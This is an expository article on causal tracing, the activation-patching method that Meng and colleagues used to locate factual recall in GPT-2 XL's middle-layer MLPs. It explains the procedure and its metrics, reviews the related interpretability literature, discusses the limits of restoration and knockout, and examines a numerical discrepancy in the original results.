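# Causal tracing and where language models recall facts: the evidence for middle-layer MLPs

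## Background: how a transformer completes a factual sentence

Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a language model's internal computations matter when it completes a factual sentence. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. They found that feed-forward modules in the middle layers strongly affect the answer while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They took this as evidence that those modules recall facts about the subject, an interpretation researchers have debated since.

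### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The correct continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is "Seattle". To continue a prompt, a GPT-family model assigns each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The tokenizer splits this prompt into seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The subject's name takes up three of them. The last subject token, "le", is important because it is the first position at which the model has the whole name.

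The model turns each token into a vector by adding an embedding for the token to an embedding for its position. A stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, then adds to that vector step by step. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. This prompt has 7 × 48 = 336 cells, not counting the starting embeddings. The model makes its prediction from only the cell for the last token, "downtown", after the last layer.

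Write $h_{i,l}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. Meng and colleagues describe each layer as adding two terms to the state it receives:

$$h_{i,l} = h_{i,l-1} + a_{i,l} + m_{i,l}$$

The term $a$ draws on the hidden states of token $i$ and of every token before it:

$$a_{i,l} = \mathrm{attn}_l\left(h_{1,l-1}, \dots, h_{i,l-1}\right)$$

The term $m$ draws on token $i$ alone, through two weight matrices that differ from layer to layer:

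$$m_{i,l} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\left(h_{i,l-1} + a_{i,l}\right)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention module and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward module, a small two-layer network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Inside the MLP, $\gamma$ rescales the input, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it (typically to four times its length), $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and $W_{proj}$ returns the result to the original length. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so a contribution from layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 40 unless something in between cancels it. Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, but the sum has the same form.

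In these equations, attention at token $i$ takes in the hidden states of other tokens, while the MLP at token $i$ takes in only token $i$'s own vector. Attention is therefore the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. If an MLP at "le" produces something that favours "Seattle", an attention module has to carry it to "downtown", where the model makes its prediction.

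Attention in a GPT model also runs in one direction. The list inside $\mathrm{attn}$ stops at $i$, so a token never draws on the tokens after it. The hidden states at "le" are therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or "was designed by". At that position the model has processed the subject but not the relation, so what it computes there about the tower cannot depend on the question, and later positions have to select the information the question calls for. This holds only when the subject comes before the relation. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", the relation comes first, so the subject tokens can draw on it. The argument also does not apply to BERT, which Google trained to fill in masked words, because every position in BERT can draw on the text to both sides.

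### Facts as triples, and the CounterFact dataset

Researchers who study factual recall write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A template for the relation turns the triple into a prompt with the object missing. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this format to measure how much factual knowledge they could get from a language model without further training. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object, and they ranked the correct object against a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. On a set of open-domain questions, the larger BERT model's top ten guesses included the right answer 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a supervised system built for the task.

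This definition concerns only the model's output, here "Seattle", and doesn't identify which part of the model produced it. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates for the same relation could score higher or lower, so they treated their scores as a lower bound.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact for their experiments. Its 21,919 records derive from ParaRel, an earlier dataset of triples with several hand-written templates per relation. Each record contains a true triple, a false object to replace the true one, a prompt, two paraphrases of that prompt, and prompts about related subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, the related subjects might include the Louvre. The false objects and related subjects are for editing experiments, in which researchers change a fact in the model and check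 what else changed. The prompts for the causal traces came from the same facts and templates. CounterFact has 20,391 different subjects but only 749 different objects, so many facts share an answer, and the relation alone narrows the possible answers considerably. For example, a model can predict that a city follows "is in downtown" even without the words "Space Needle".

### What researchers believed about MLPs before 2022

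MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and until 2020 they had attracted much less study than attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what they do. Leaving out bias terms, one can write the module as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $K$ corresponds to $W_{fc}$ above and $V$ to $W_{proj}$. Each vector $k_i$ is a key. Its dot product with the input measures how well the input matches it, and the function $f$ turns the match into a coefficient. The output is the sum of the value vectors $v_i$, each weighted by its coefficient. Nothing in the algebra is new here. The claim with empirical content is that the keys respond to recognisable patterns and that the values favour the words likely to come next.

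To test it, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 10 keys from each layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern in the passages for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word. From layer 10 upwards the passages more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower layers, the token that a value vector favoured most almost never matched the token that followed the key's top passage. From layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A single memory also seldom determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least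 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

That is good evidence that MLPs detect patterns, but weaker evidence that they store facts, because a key that responds to passages about television shows does not record who made which show. Meng and colleagues list this work among studies of masked models, but it used a left-to-right model, so it is a closer precedent for theirs than they acknowledged. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description, starting from the same equation and presenting it as one interpretation of the MLP.

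Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the step from patterns to facts. A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP, that is, one of the coefficients above. Working with the 12-layer version of BERT, they raised each neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded along the way:

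$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons with high scores that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no such effect.

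By 2021 there was causal evidence that a few MLP neurons influence a factual answer, but two features of the method limit what it shows about location. Dai and colleagues adjusted their filter until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the small number is partly their choice. They also examined neurons only at the masked token, where BERT produces the answer. Most of the neurons they found there were in the topmost layers, but the method could not have detected a contribution at the subject's name.

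### Why probing could not settle the question

One way to look for the fact at the subject is to train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property, such as the city a landmark is in, from hidden states collected over many prompts. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the property.

A probe may find information in the hidden states that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to how probing is set up. The probe is trained separately, after the model, and the model's own predictions do not affect the result. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training data, and probes do fairly well even on the hidden states of a randomly initialised network.

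In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's hidden states can contain information that the model makes little use of when predicting words. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they tested how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Erasing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The probe's accuracy was similar for detailed part-of-speech tags, at 89.5%, but erasing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Across the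 six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

The phrase-boundary result applies only to the end of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Still, it shows that recovering information from a hidden state doesn't establish that the model uses that information there. If a probe recovered "Seattle" from the hidden state at "le", the model's answer might still not depend on that hidden state. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the answer.

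### Causal mediation analysis

The framework for doing this came from statistics and epidemiology. Robins and Greenland split a total effect into direct and indirect parts in 1992, and Pearl later renamed the parts "natural" effects, according to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015). The example in Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper that dates from 2001, is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable on the path from the treatment to the outcome. To isolate its role for a given patient, withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it. Any change in recovery must have come through the aspirin. With $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome,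 the average natural indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E\left(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\right) - E\left(Y_{x^*}\right)$$

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at that level, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. A mediator can therefore be indispensable even when its indirect effect is zero.

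The indirect effect is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a language model, researchers can run the same sentence repeatedly, record every internal value, and set any of them by hand. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to use this for language models, in a study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. That change is the total effect of the substitution. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set one neuron, at the position of that word, to the value it had taken when the word was "man".

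The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the units that make up the attention modules) had as much effect as changing all of them. The influential heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the influential neurons were mostly in the embeddings and the first layer. Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the system is nonlinear.

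Causal tracing applies this design to facts. The intact name "Space Needle" corresponds to the drug, and a damaged version of the name corresponds to no treatment. The mediator is a hidden state somewhere in the grid, and the outcome is the probability of "Seattle".

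## The causal tracing procedure

To trace a fact, researchers run a model on a prompt once normally and once with the subject's name damaged. Then they run it again with the name still damaged, but restore one internal activation to its value from the normal run and check whether the correct answer returns. They repeat this last step for every activation they want to test. Meng and colleagues devised the procedure for GPT-2 XL, and studies of newer models still follow it closely, including *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026).

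Copying activations from one run into another is generally called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name "causal tracing" because some authors use it for any patch of clean activations into a corrupted run, while others use it only when the prompt is corrupted with random noise. Meng and colleagues used random noise.

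### Choosing facts the model knows

Causal tracing measures how a model loses and regains a correct answer, so it requires facts the model already gets right. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue text from CounterFact's templates, always taking the most probable next token, and kept a continuation if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They used the text up to the object as the prompt and sampled 1,000 such prompts. The model gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0%.

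Other researchers filter differently. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, accepted a fact if GPT-J produced the correct object anywhere in its first 36 tokens. It did so for about a third of the facts, and they used 652 of them. Park and Jo required the first predicted token to match the whole answer, which limits the test to one-token answers. Because models complete different facts correctly, filters like these give each model its own set of prompts, so any difference between two models' traces may come partly from the facts tested.

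### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt, and researchers store every hidden state, along with every MLP and attention output they plan to test. In *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a code replication, Arora (2023) ran GPT-2 XL on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and got a probability of 0.976 for "Seattle".

**The corrupted run.** The model processes the same prompt, but as soon as it has turned the tokens into embeddings, researchers add random noise to the embedding $e_i$ of every subject token:

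$$e_i \leftarrow e_i + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2 I), \qquad \nu = 3\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. Each entry of the vector gets its own random noise, typically about three times as large as the normal variation between tokens, so little information about the name remains. In Arora's replication, $\nu$ is about 0.135. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used 0.025, and Hase and colleagues used 0.094.

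The words after the subject enter the model intact, but attention begins to spread the corruption to them in the first layer. In Arora's corrupted run, the probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.026. "Seattle" ranked third, just behind "Los" and "San", the first words of several city names, and just ahead of "Toronto" and "Chicago". The model evidently retained the information that the answer was a large North American city, but not which one. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47% across Meng and colleagues' 1,000 facts.

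In the **restored run**, the model starts again from the noisy embeddings. At one chosen token and layer, researchers overwrite the hidden state with the value they stored in the clean run. They then let the model finish without further interference.

Suppose they restore the hidden state at "le" after layer 20. Everything the model computed before that point matches the corrupted run, and only one of the seven hidden states at layer 20 changes. From the next layer on, "is", "in" and "downtown" can attend to the clean vector, but the tokens before "le" cannot, because attention runs only backwards. "le" still attends to the corrupted tokens before it, so its state can drift away from the clean values again. The model recovers the answer only if its later layers can extract enough information from this one vector while most of their other input is still corrupted.

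The results for some cells of the grid follow from the model's architecture and from where the noise is added, so the experiment is informative only about the cells in between. Restoring the final hidden state at "downtown" brings back the full clean probability, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Restoring the final hidden state at any other token has no effect, because no later layer uses it. Restoring the starting embedding of "is", "in" or "downtown" also has no effect, because no noise was added to it.

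Researchers then repeat the restored run for every token and layer, which makes 336 restored runs for a seven-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues used ten draws of noise per prompt because one draw may leave more of the name intact than another. This brings the total to 3,360 restored runs, not counting separate tests of MLP and attention outputs. Arora used a single fixed draw, so his corrupted and restored runs differed only in the restored activation. Like Hase and colleagues, he also added noise to "The", which makes four damaged tokens instead of three.

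### Measuring the recovery

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_{i,l}}(o)$ its probability when researchers restore the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. If the object has several tokens, these are normally the probabilities of its first token. The total effect (TE) is the probability that the corruption removes:

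$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a hidden state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{i,l} = P_{*,\,h_{i,l}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the hidden state as the mediator. Averaging over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE).

Hase and colleagues give the probabilities for one prompt in GPT-J, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one hidden state at the token "le" raised the probability to 0.600, a number invented for illustration, the indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599.

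A gain of 0.599 is large for this fact, but a fact with a clean probability of 0.3 could never show one that size. Hase and colleagues therefore used a fractional effect, which divides the recovery by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IE}_{i,l}}{\mathrm{TE}} = \frac{P_{*,\,h_{i,l}}(o) - P_*(o)}{P(o) - P_*(o)}$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. Zero means restoration had no effect, and one means it brought back the full clean probability. The fraction can be negative, if restoration makes the correct answer even less likely, or greater than one.

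The choice between raw and fractional effects matters most when researchers average over facts. If one fact has a total effect of 0.9, another has a total effect of 0.1, and restoration recovers 0.09 in both, the fractions are 10% and 90%, with a mean of 50%. But dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives only 18%. Park and Jo compute the fraction for each fact and then average, which gives every fact equal weight however confident the model was. However, the fraction becomes unstable when the total effect is small. If corruption lowers the probability by only 0.01, a recovery of 0.02 counts as 200%. Park and Jo therefore excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 from one comparison.

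The indirect effects of different cells do not add up to the total effect. The hidden state at "le" after layer 20 includes whatever the model had added there by layer 19. If restoring the state after either layer recovers 0.6 of the probability, the two states probably carry much of the same information, and adding their effects would count that shared information twice.

### Restoring ten layers at once

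Researchers can also restore the output of a single MLP ($m_{i,l}$) or attention module ($a_{i,l}$) instead of the whole hidden state, which should show which kind of module matters. But Meng and colleagues found generally negligible effects when they tried this one layer at a time.

The reason becomes clearer if one writes the hidden state as a sum. Meng and colleagues number the layers in these experiments from 0 to 47, so

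$$h_{i,l} = e_i + \sum_{k=0}^{l} \left(a_{i,k} + m_{i,k}\right)$$

After layer 20 this sum has 43 terms: the embedding, 21 attention outputs and 21 MLP outputs. Restoring the hidden state corrects all 43, while restoring one MLP output corrects only that term and leaves the rest unchanged, including the noise in the embedding. The MLP in the next layer then receives a vector that is still mostly damaged and produces a damaged output.

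Meng and colleagues took the negligible effects as a sign that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. They therefore restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers together, at one token:

$$m_{i,k} \leftarrow m_{i,k}^{\mathrm{clean}} \quad \text{for } k = l-4, \dots, l+5$$

They did the same for attention outputs. This series of layers is the restoration window. A window's indirect effect is defined as before, except that the restored run now contains ten clean outputs.

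Accumulation may not be the only reason that windows work better. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that a window's peak effect was usually larger than the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one at a time. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them can perform alone, or that the window may block noise, because overwriting all ten MLP outputs removes the effect of damaged inputs to those MLPs. In the second case, the measured effect would overstate how much those layers contribute. Still, the negligible single-layer effects are evidence against the idea that one MLP layer supplies the fact and its output is enough to restore the answer.

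Each layer number on a plot of MLP or attention effects therefore stands for a window of ten layers. The value at layer 20 is the joint effect of layers 16 to 25, and the value at layer 21 is that of layers 17 to 26. Neighbouring values share nine of their ten layers, so the curve looks smooth even if the contributions of individual layers are not. A peak at layer 20 means that the window around it had the largest effect, but the layer that matters most could be anywhere in that window.

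Windows at the ends of the network are also shorter. At layer 0 the window covers only layers 0 to 5, and at layer 47 only layers 43 to 47, so effects there may look small partly because fewer layers were restored. Hase and colleagues used ten-layer windows in GPT-J and found that the peaks for individual facts clustered a few layers in from each end. The peaks moved closer to the ends when the window was narrower.

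Conventions also vary between implementations. Arora's window runs from $l-5$ to $l+4$, so his layer 20 covers layers 15 to 24. Hase and colleagues normally restored five layers, and at each layer they kept the largest effect found at any token, so their curves do not always describe the last subject token. Plots of whole hidden states use no window. Layer 20 in these plots is a single vector that includes every contribution up to that layer, so a peak there means something different from a peak at layer 20 for MLP outputs.

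Even with a fixed convention, the peak layer for one fact can vary with the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three prompts that all led the model to complete a statement about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Their traces peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20, and the paper concludes that causal tracing may be unsuitable for localizing knowledge to a single layer.

### What a recovered answer establishes

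If restoring the hidden state at "le" brings "Seattle" back, that state is sufficient for the rest of the model to produce the answer, given the other conditions in the corrupted run, including an intact relation, working later layers and this particular kind of damage. The recovery is usually partial, so sufficiency is a matter of degree.

As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching can't detect components that do the same thing in the clean and corrupted runs. For example, some part of the model presumably identifies that "is in downtown" should be followed by a city. If corrupting the subject doesn't affect that part, restoring it changes nothing, even though the model needs it to answer.

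A recovery also does not prove that the restored state is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses the mistake of calling a set of components "the mechanism" for a behaviour because patching them changes the output. Another set might work just as well, and the model might have produced the behaviour without the first set. A component is necessary on a given input if the model would not have produced the behaviour without it. A restored run does not test this, because it removes nothing from a working model.

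Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the gap with two small circuits. In one, the model needs both component A and component B to produce the answer, while in the other, either one alone is enough.

| How the model gets the answer | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Damage only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No recovery, because B is still damaged | The answer is lost |
| It needs either A or B | The answer returns | The answer survives, because B still works |

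The top row matches Pearl's patient who needs the drug and the aspirin together, so the model may still use a state whose cell in a causal trace is blank. The bottom row is a case of redundancy, and researchers have measured something like it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) changed internal features linked to relations between words, then checked what a probe detected. For hypernymy, which connects "dog" to the broader term "animal", the features scored high on sufficiency and low on necessity. The paper attributes this to the models encoding the relation redundantly across many features.

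Researchers also want to know how the information got into the restored state. A state can contain information that another part of the model computed, and a module can compute something without storing the fact in its weights.

A hidden state carries information if later layers can use it to produce the answer. A positive trace is direct evidence of this, but it doesn't show what the information is. The noise destroys the information about which building the prompt names, so restoring a state that only identified the Space Needle could bring back the answer if later layers could look up the city. Restoring a state that already encoded "Seattle" could too. Either would produce a high indirect effect at "le".

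A module computes information if its output contains that information in a form its inputs did not. Restoring a hidden state can't show which module computed the information, because the state is a sum over all the layers so far. Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoring a component at a given layer in effect gives it clean versions of everything before it. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output recovers "Prize". Restoring only the head's output does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoration alone would therefore identify the neuron but miss the head that supplies half of its input.

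Restoring MLP outputs is a more specific test, since the restored vectors contain only what those MLPs added. But the MLPs produced them from clean inputs and may have amplified or reformatted something that earlier layers had already computed. In a further experiment, called severing, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values to test whether the effect of a hidden state depends on later MLP computation.

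A module's weights store a fact if they contain the association between subject and object, rather than that association being in the module's inputs or elsewhere in the network. Causal tracing changes activations but not weights, so it can't test storage directly. Meng and colleagues hypothesized from their traces that middle-layer MLPs store facts, then tested this by editing weights. Hase and colleagues compared traces with the results of edits and concluded that tracing is about where a model's representations carry factual information, not where best to change the weights.

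### Restoration and knockout

In a knockout, by contrast, researchers run the model on the intact prompt, disable one component, and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If the model no longer predicts the answer, it needed that component, at least in the sense that nothing else made up for the loss.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used two forms of knockout. The first blocked attention from one token to another by setting the attention score to minus infinity before scores were converted into weights, so that the weight became zero. They used this to test whether the last token of the prompt needed information from the subject tokens at particular layers. They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, because information blocked at one layer might already have crossed at an earlier one. The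 second form set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. They say the attention experiment tests where critical information propagates, while causal tracing tests where it is located.

Comparing the numbers from knockout and restoration takes some care. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues zeroed module outputs, the layer number marked the start of the window rather than its middle. They also measured how many words related to the subject they could still decode from its hidden state, instead of the probability of the answer. Park and Jo's version is closer to causal tracing. They zeroed the MLP outputs in a centred ten-layer window at the last subject token and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct object:

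$$\Delta \log P(o) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{knockout}}(o)$$

Knockout can cause a large drop through general disruption. An activation at "le" may help represent that the text is in English or that the subject is a landmark, and setting it to zero removes this information along with anything specific to the Space Needle. Restoration is more selective because the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the subject.

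A small drop can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little in a normal run but take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study they cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a knockout would have revealed only the remaining 30%.

Agreement between restoration and knockout is stronger evidence than either alone, because restoration can miss components that work only in combination and knockout can miss components that have a backup. In two diffusion language models, Park and Jo found that the MLP windows whose restoration recovered the most were mostly the ones whose removal did the most harm. This supports the claim that the MLP outputs in those windows are both sufficient and necessary to a substantial degree. It doesn't show that the weights of those MLPs store the facts, since neither experiment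 changes the weights.

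## What the original traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found two sites where restoring activations recovers much of the correct answer's probability. The early site is at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, where MLP outputs have a larger effect than attention outputs. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, where attention outputs have the larger effect. The pattern holds on average, but some individual facts depart from it.

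### Both sites in a single prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the two sites in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, the first version of the paper, with a prompt about the sport that Shaquille O'Neal plays. They ran GPT-2 XL on a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe, then copied hidden states from that run, one at a time, into the run on O'Neal's sentence, without adding noise. The model answered "basketball" when nothing was copied, but copying a single hidden state could change the answer to "soccer". The strong effects were concentrated at the early and late sites.

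This example rules out one uninteresting explanation of a positive trace, which is that restoring a state in a noisy run helps simply because the later layers then have one less abnormal vector to process. O'Neal's run contained no abnormal vectors, and the copied vector still changed the answer to Rapinoe's sport. The vector must have carried information specific to her, though that could be either her identity or her sport.

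Meng and colleagues proposed that the early site retrieves abstract knowledge about the subject and the late site selects the output word, a distinction they called "knowing" versus "saying". Traces alone can't establish this distinction, because an effect at either site is only a change in the probability of one word. In the abstract of the published version, they dropped both terms and described steps in middle-layer feed-forward modules that "mediate factual predictions".

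The published version opens with a fact about the Space Needle instead. This fact is unusually easy for the model. In Arora's replication, the correct answer has a probability of 0.976 when the prompt is uncorrupted. Effects on a typical fact are much smaller than those in the paper's best-known figure.

### Averages over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points, which matches, to within rounding, the fall in probability from 27.0% to 8.47% under corruption. Restoring everything would recover this much on average. The effects below are also differences in probability, given in percentage points.

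Prompts differ in length, so Meng and colleagues averaged over tokens with the same role, such as the last subject token in each prompt. The table gives the main results. Entries marked "calculated" come from adding or subtracting the corrupted baseline of 8.47%.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect | Average probability after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 15.0% (see below) |
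| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, window centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points | 15.0% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 10.1% (calculated) |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, window centred on layer 32 | 8.0 points (calculated) | 16.5% |

The 8.7-point figure means that restoring one vector at the last subject token recovers 47% of what the corruption removed. That vector is one of 336 in a seven-token prompt, and the other subject tokens remain corrupted. This is strong evidence that, on average, much of the information the model needs passes through this position.

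The MLP effect at the last subject token is about four times the attention effect. Meng and colleagues took this to suggest "a decisive role for MLP modules at the early site". But attention also matters there, despite its small effect, because it has to bring over information from "Space" and "Need" before any MLP at "le" can respond to the whole name "Space Needle". As in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, restoring only the attention outputs can miss this contribution, because the embedding of "le" is still noisy.

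One cannot attribute the 2.1-point difference between the hidden-state effect and the MLP effect to attention. The two interventions overlap, but neither is part of the other, because only the restored hidden state includes a clean embedding.

MLPs at the subject have their largest average effect in earlier layers than attention at the end of the prompt does. The MLP window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and the attention window centred on layer 32 covers layers 28 to 37, so the two don't overlap. One would expect this order if attention carries forward something the MLPs helped to produce.

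The hidden-state peak is at layer 15, before seven of the MLP window's ten layers (16 to 22) have run, so that state can't be the finished output of those seven MLPs. Restoring the state may work partly because it gives the later MLPs a clean input, a possibility that Meng and colleagues examined with their severing test.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also reports 95% confidence intervals, and the peaks at both sites differed significantly from the effects around them. With 1,000 facts, the averages are fairly precise, but that doesn't imply that most facts resemble the average.

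### A discrepancy in the hidden-state result

The two hidden-state entries in the table are inconsistent. In the main text, Meng and colleagues report an average indirect effect of 8.7 points at layer 15. Added to the corrupted baseline, this gives a restored probability of

$$8.47\% + 8.7\% \approx 17.2\%$$

In the appendix, Meng and colleagues report that the maximum, around the 15th layer, was only 15.0%. That would make the indirect effect

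$$15.0\% - 8.47\% \approx 6.5\%$$

Only the hidden-state figure is inconsistent, by about two points, which is too much for rounding to explain. The MLP figures, 15.0% in the appendix and an effect of 6.6 points in the main text, are consistent to within rounding, as is the total effect.

The paper's first version provides some evidence about the discrepancy but does not resolve it. In that version, Meng and colleagues already reported all the appendix numbers, including the 15.0%, and gave the size of the noise as 0.1. In the published version, they reported exactly the same corrupted probability, 8.47%, but defined the noise as three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which came to about 0.135 in Arora's replication. A new run with stronger noise would almost certainly have changed the probability, so either they carried the appendix results over from the first version or the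 description of the noise as 0.1 was inexact. They may have measured the 8.7 points separately, or one of the two hidden-state numbers may be an error.

The discrepancy affects the size of the effect but not its location. If 8.7 points is correct, a single hidden state recovers 47% of the total effect, more than a window of ten MLP outputs does. If 15.0% is correct, it recovers 35%, about the same as the MLP window. Anyone comparing another model with GPT-2 XL should check which figure the comparison uses.

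The location of the MLP peak is similarly imprecise. The appendix places it at layer 17. Meng and colleagues first chose layer 15 to edit and described it as the centre of the MLP effect. In the published version they used layer 18 and described it the same way. Windows centred on layers 15 and 18 share seven of their ten layers, so the measurement supports "middle layers" but not any particular layer.

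### Why the late site was expected and the early site was not

Meng and colleagues called the late site "unsurprising" and the early site "a new discovery". The late site follows largely from the architecture. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at the last prompt token, so restoring that state must recover the full 18.6 points. Restoring the state a few layers earlier should still have a large effect, because little computation remains.

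The architecture also explains why attention matters at the last prompt token. That token receives no noise, so any difference between the clean and corrupted runs must first reach it through attention. In the experiment, attention mattered most around layer 32 of 48, though the architecture would have allowed the transfer to happen in the first few layers.

If attention had copied the pieces of the name to the end of the prompt by layer 5, and the model had then looked up the city there, there might have been no early site in the middle layers. Restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 would have had no effect, because no later computation would have used it. A positive effect at layer 15 means that attention in some later layer still takes useful information from that position. So for the average fact in the sample, the model does a good deal of processing at the subject's name before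 it passes the result on.

At least one of the subject's tokens had to matter, because they are the only source of information about the subject. But that information could have remained spread over several tokens, so that restoring any one of them had little effect. No earlier experiment had looked for it at those tokens in a GPT model. Dai and colleagues had measured neurons only at BERT's masked token, which corresponds more closely to the late site.

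The strong MLP effects at the last subject token remained when Meng and colleagues repeated the traces with noise on the following token as well. Without that extra noise, the last subject token is also the last token with added noise, so one objection is that its importance might reflect where the noise ends rather than where the name ends.

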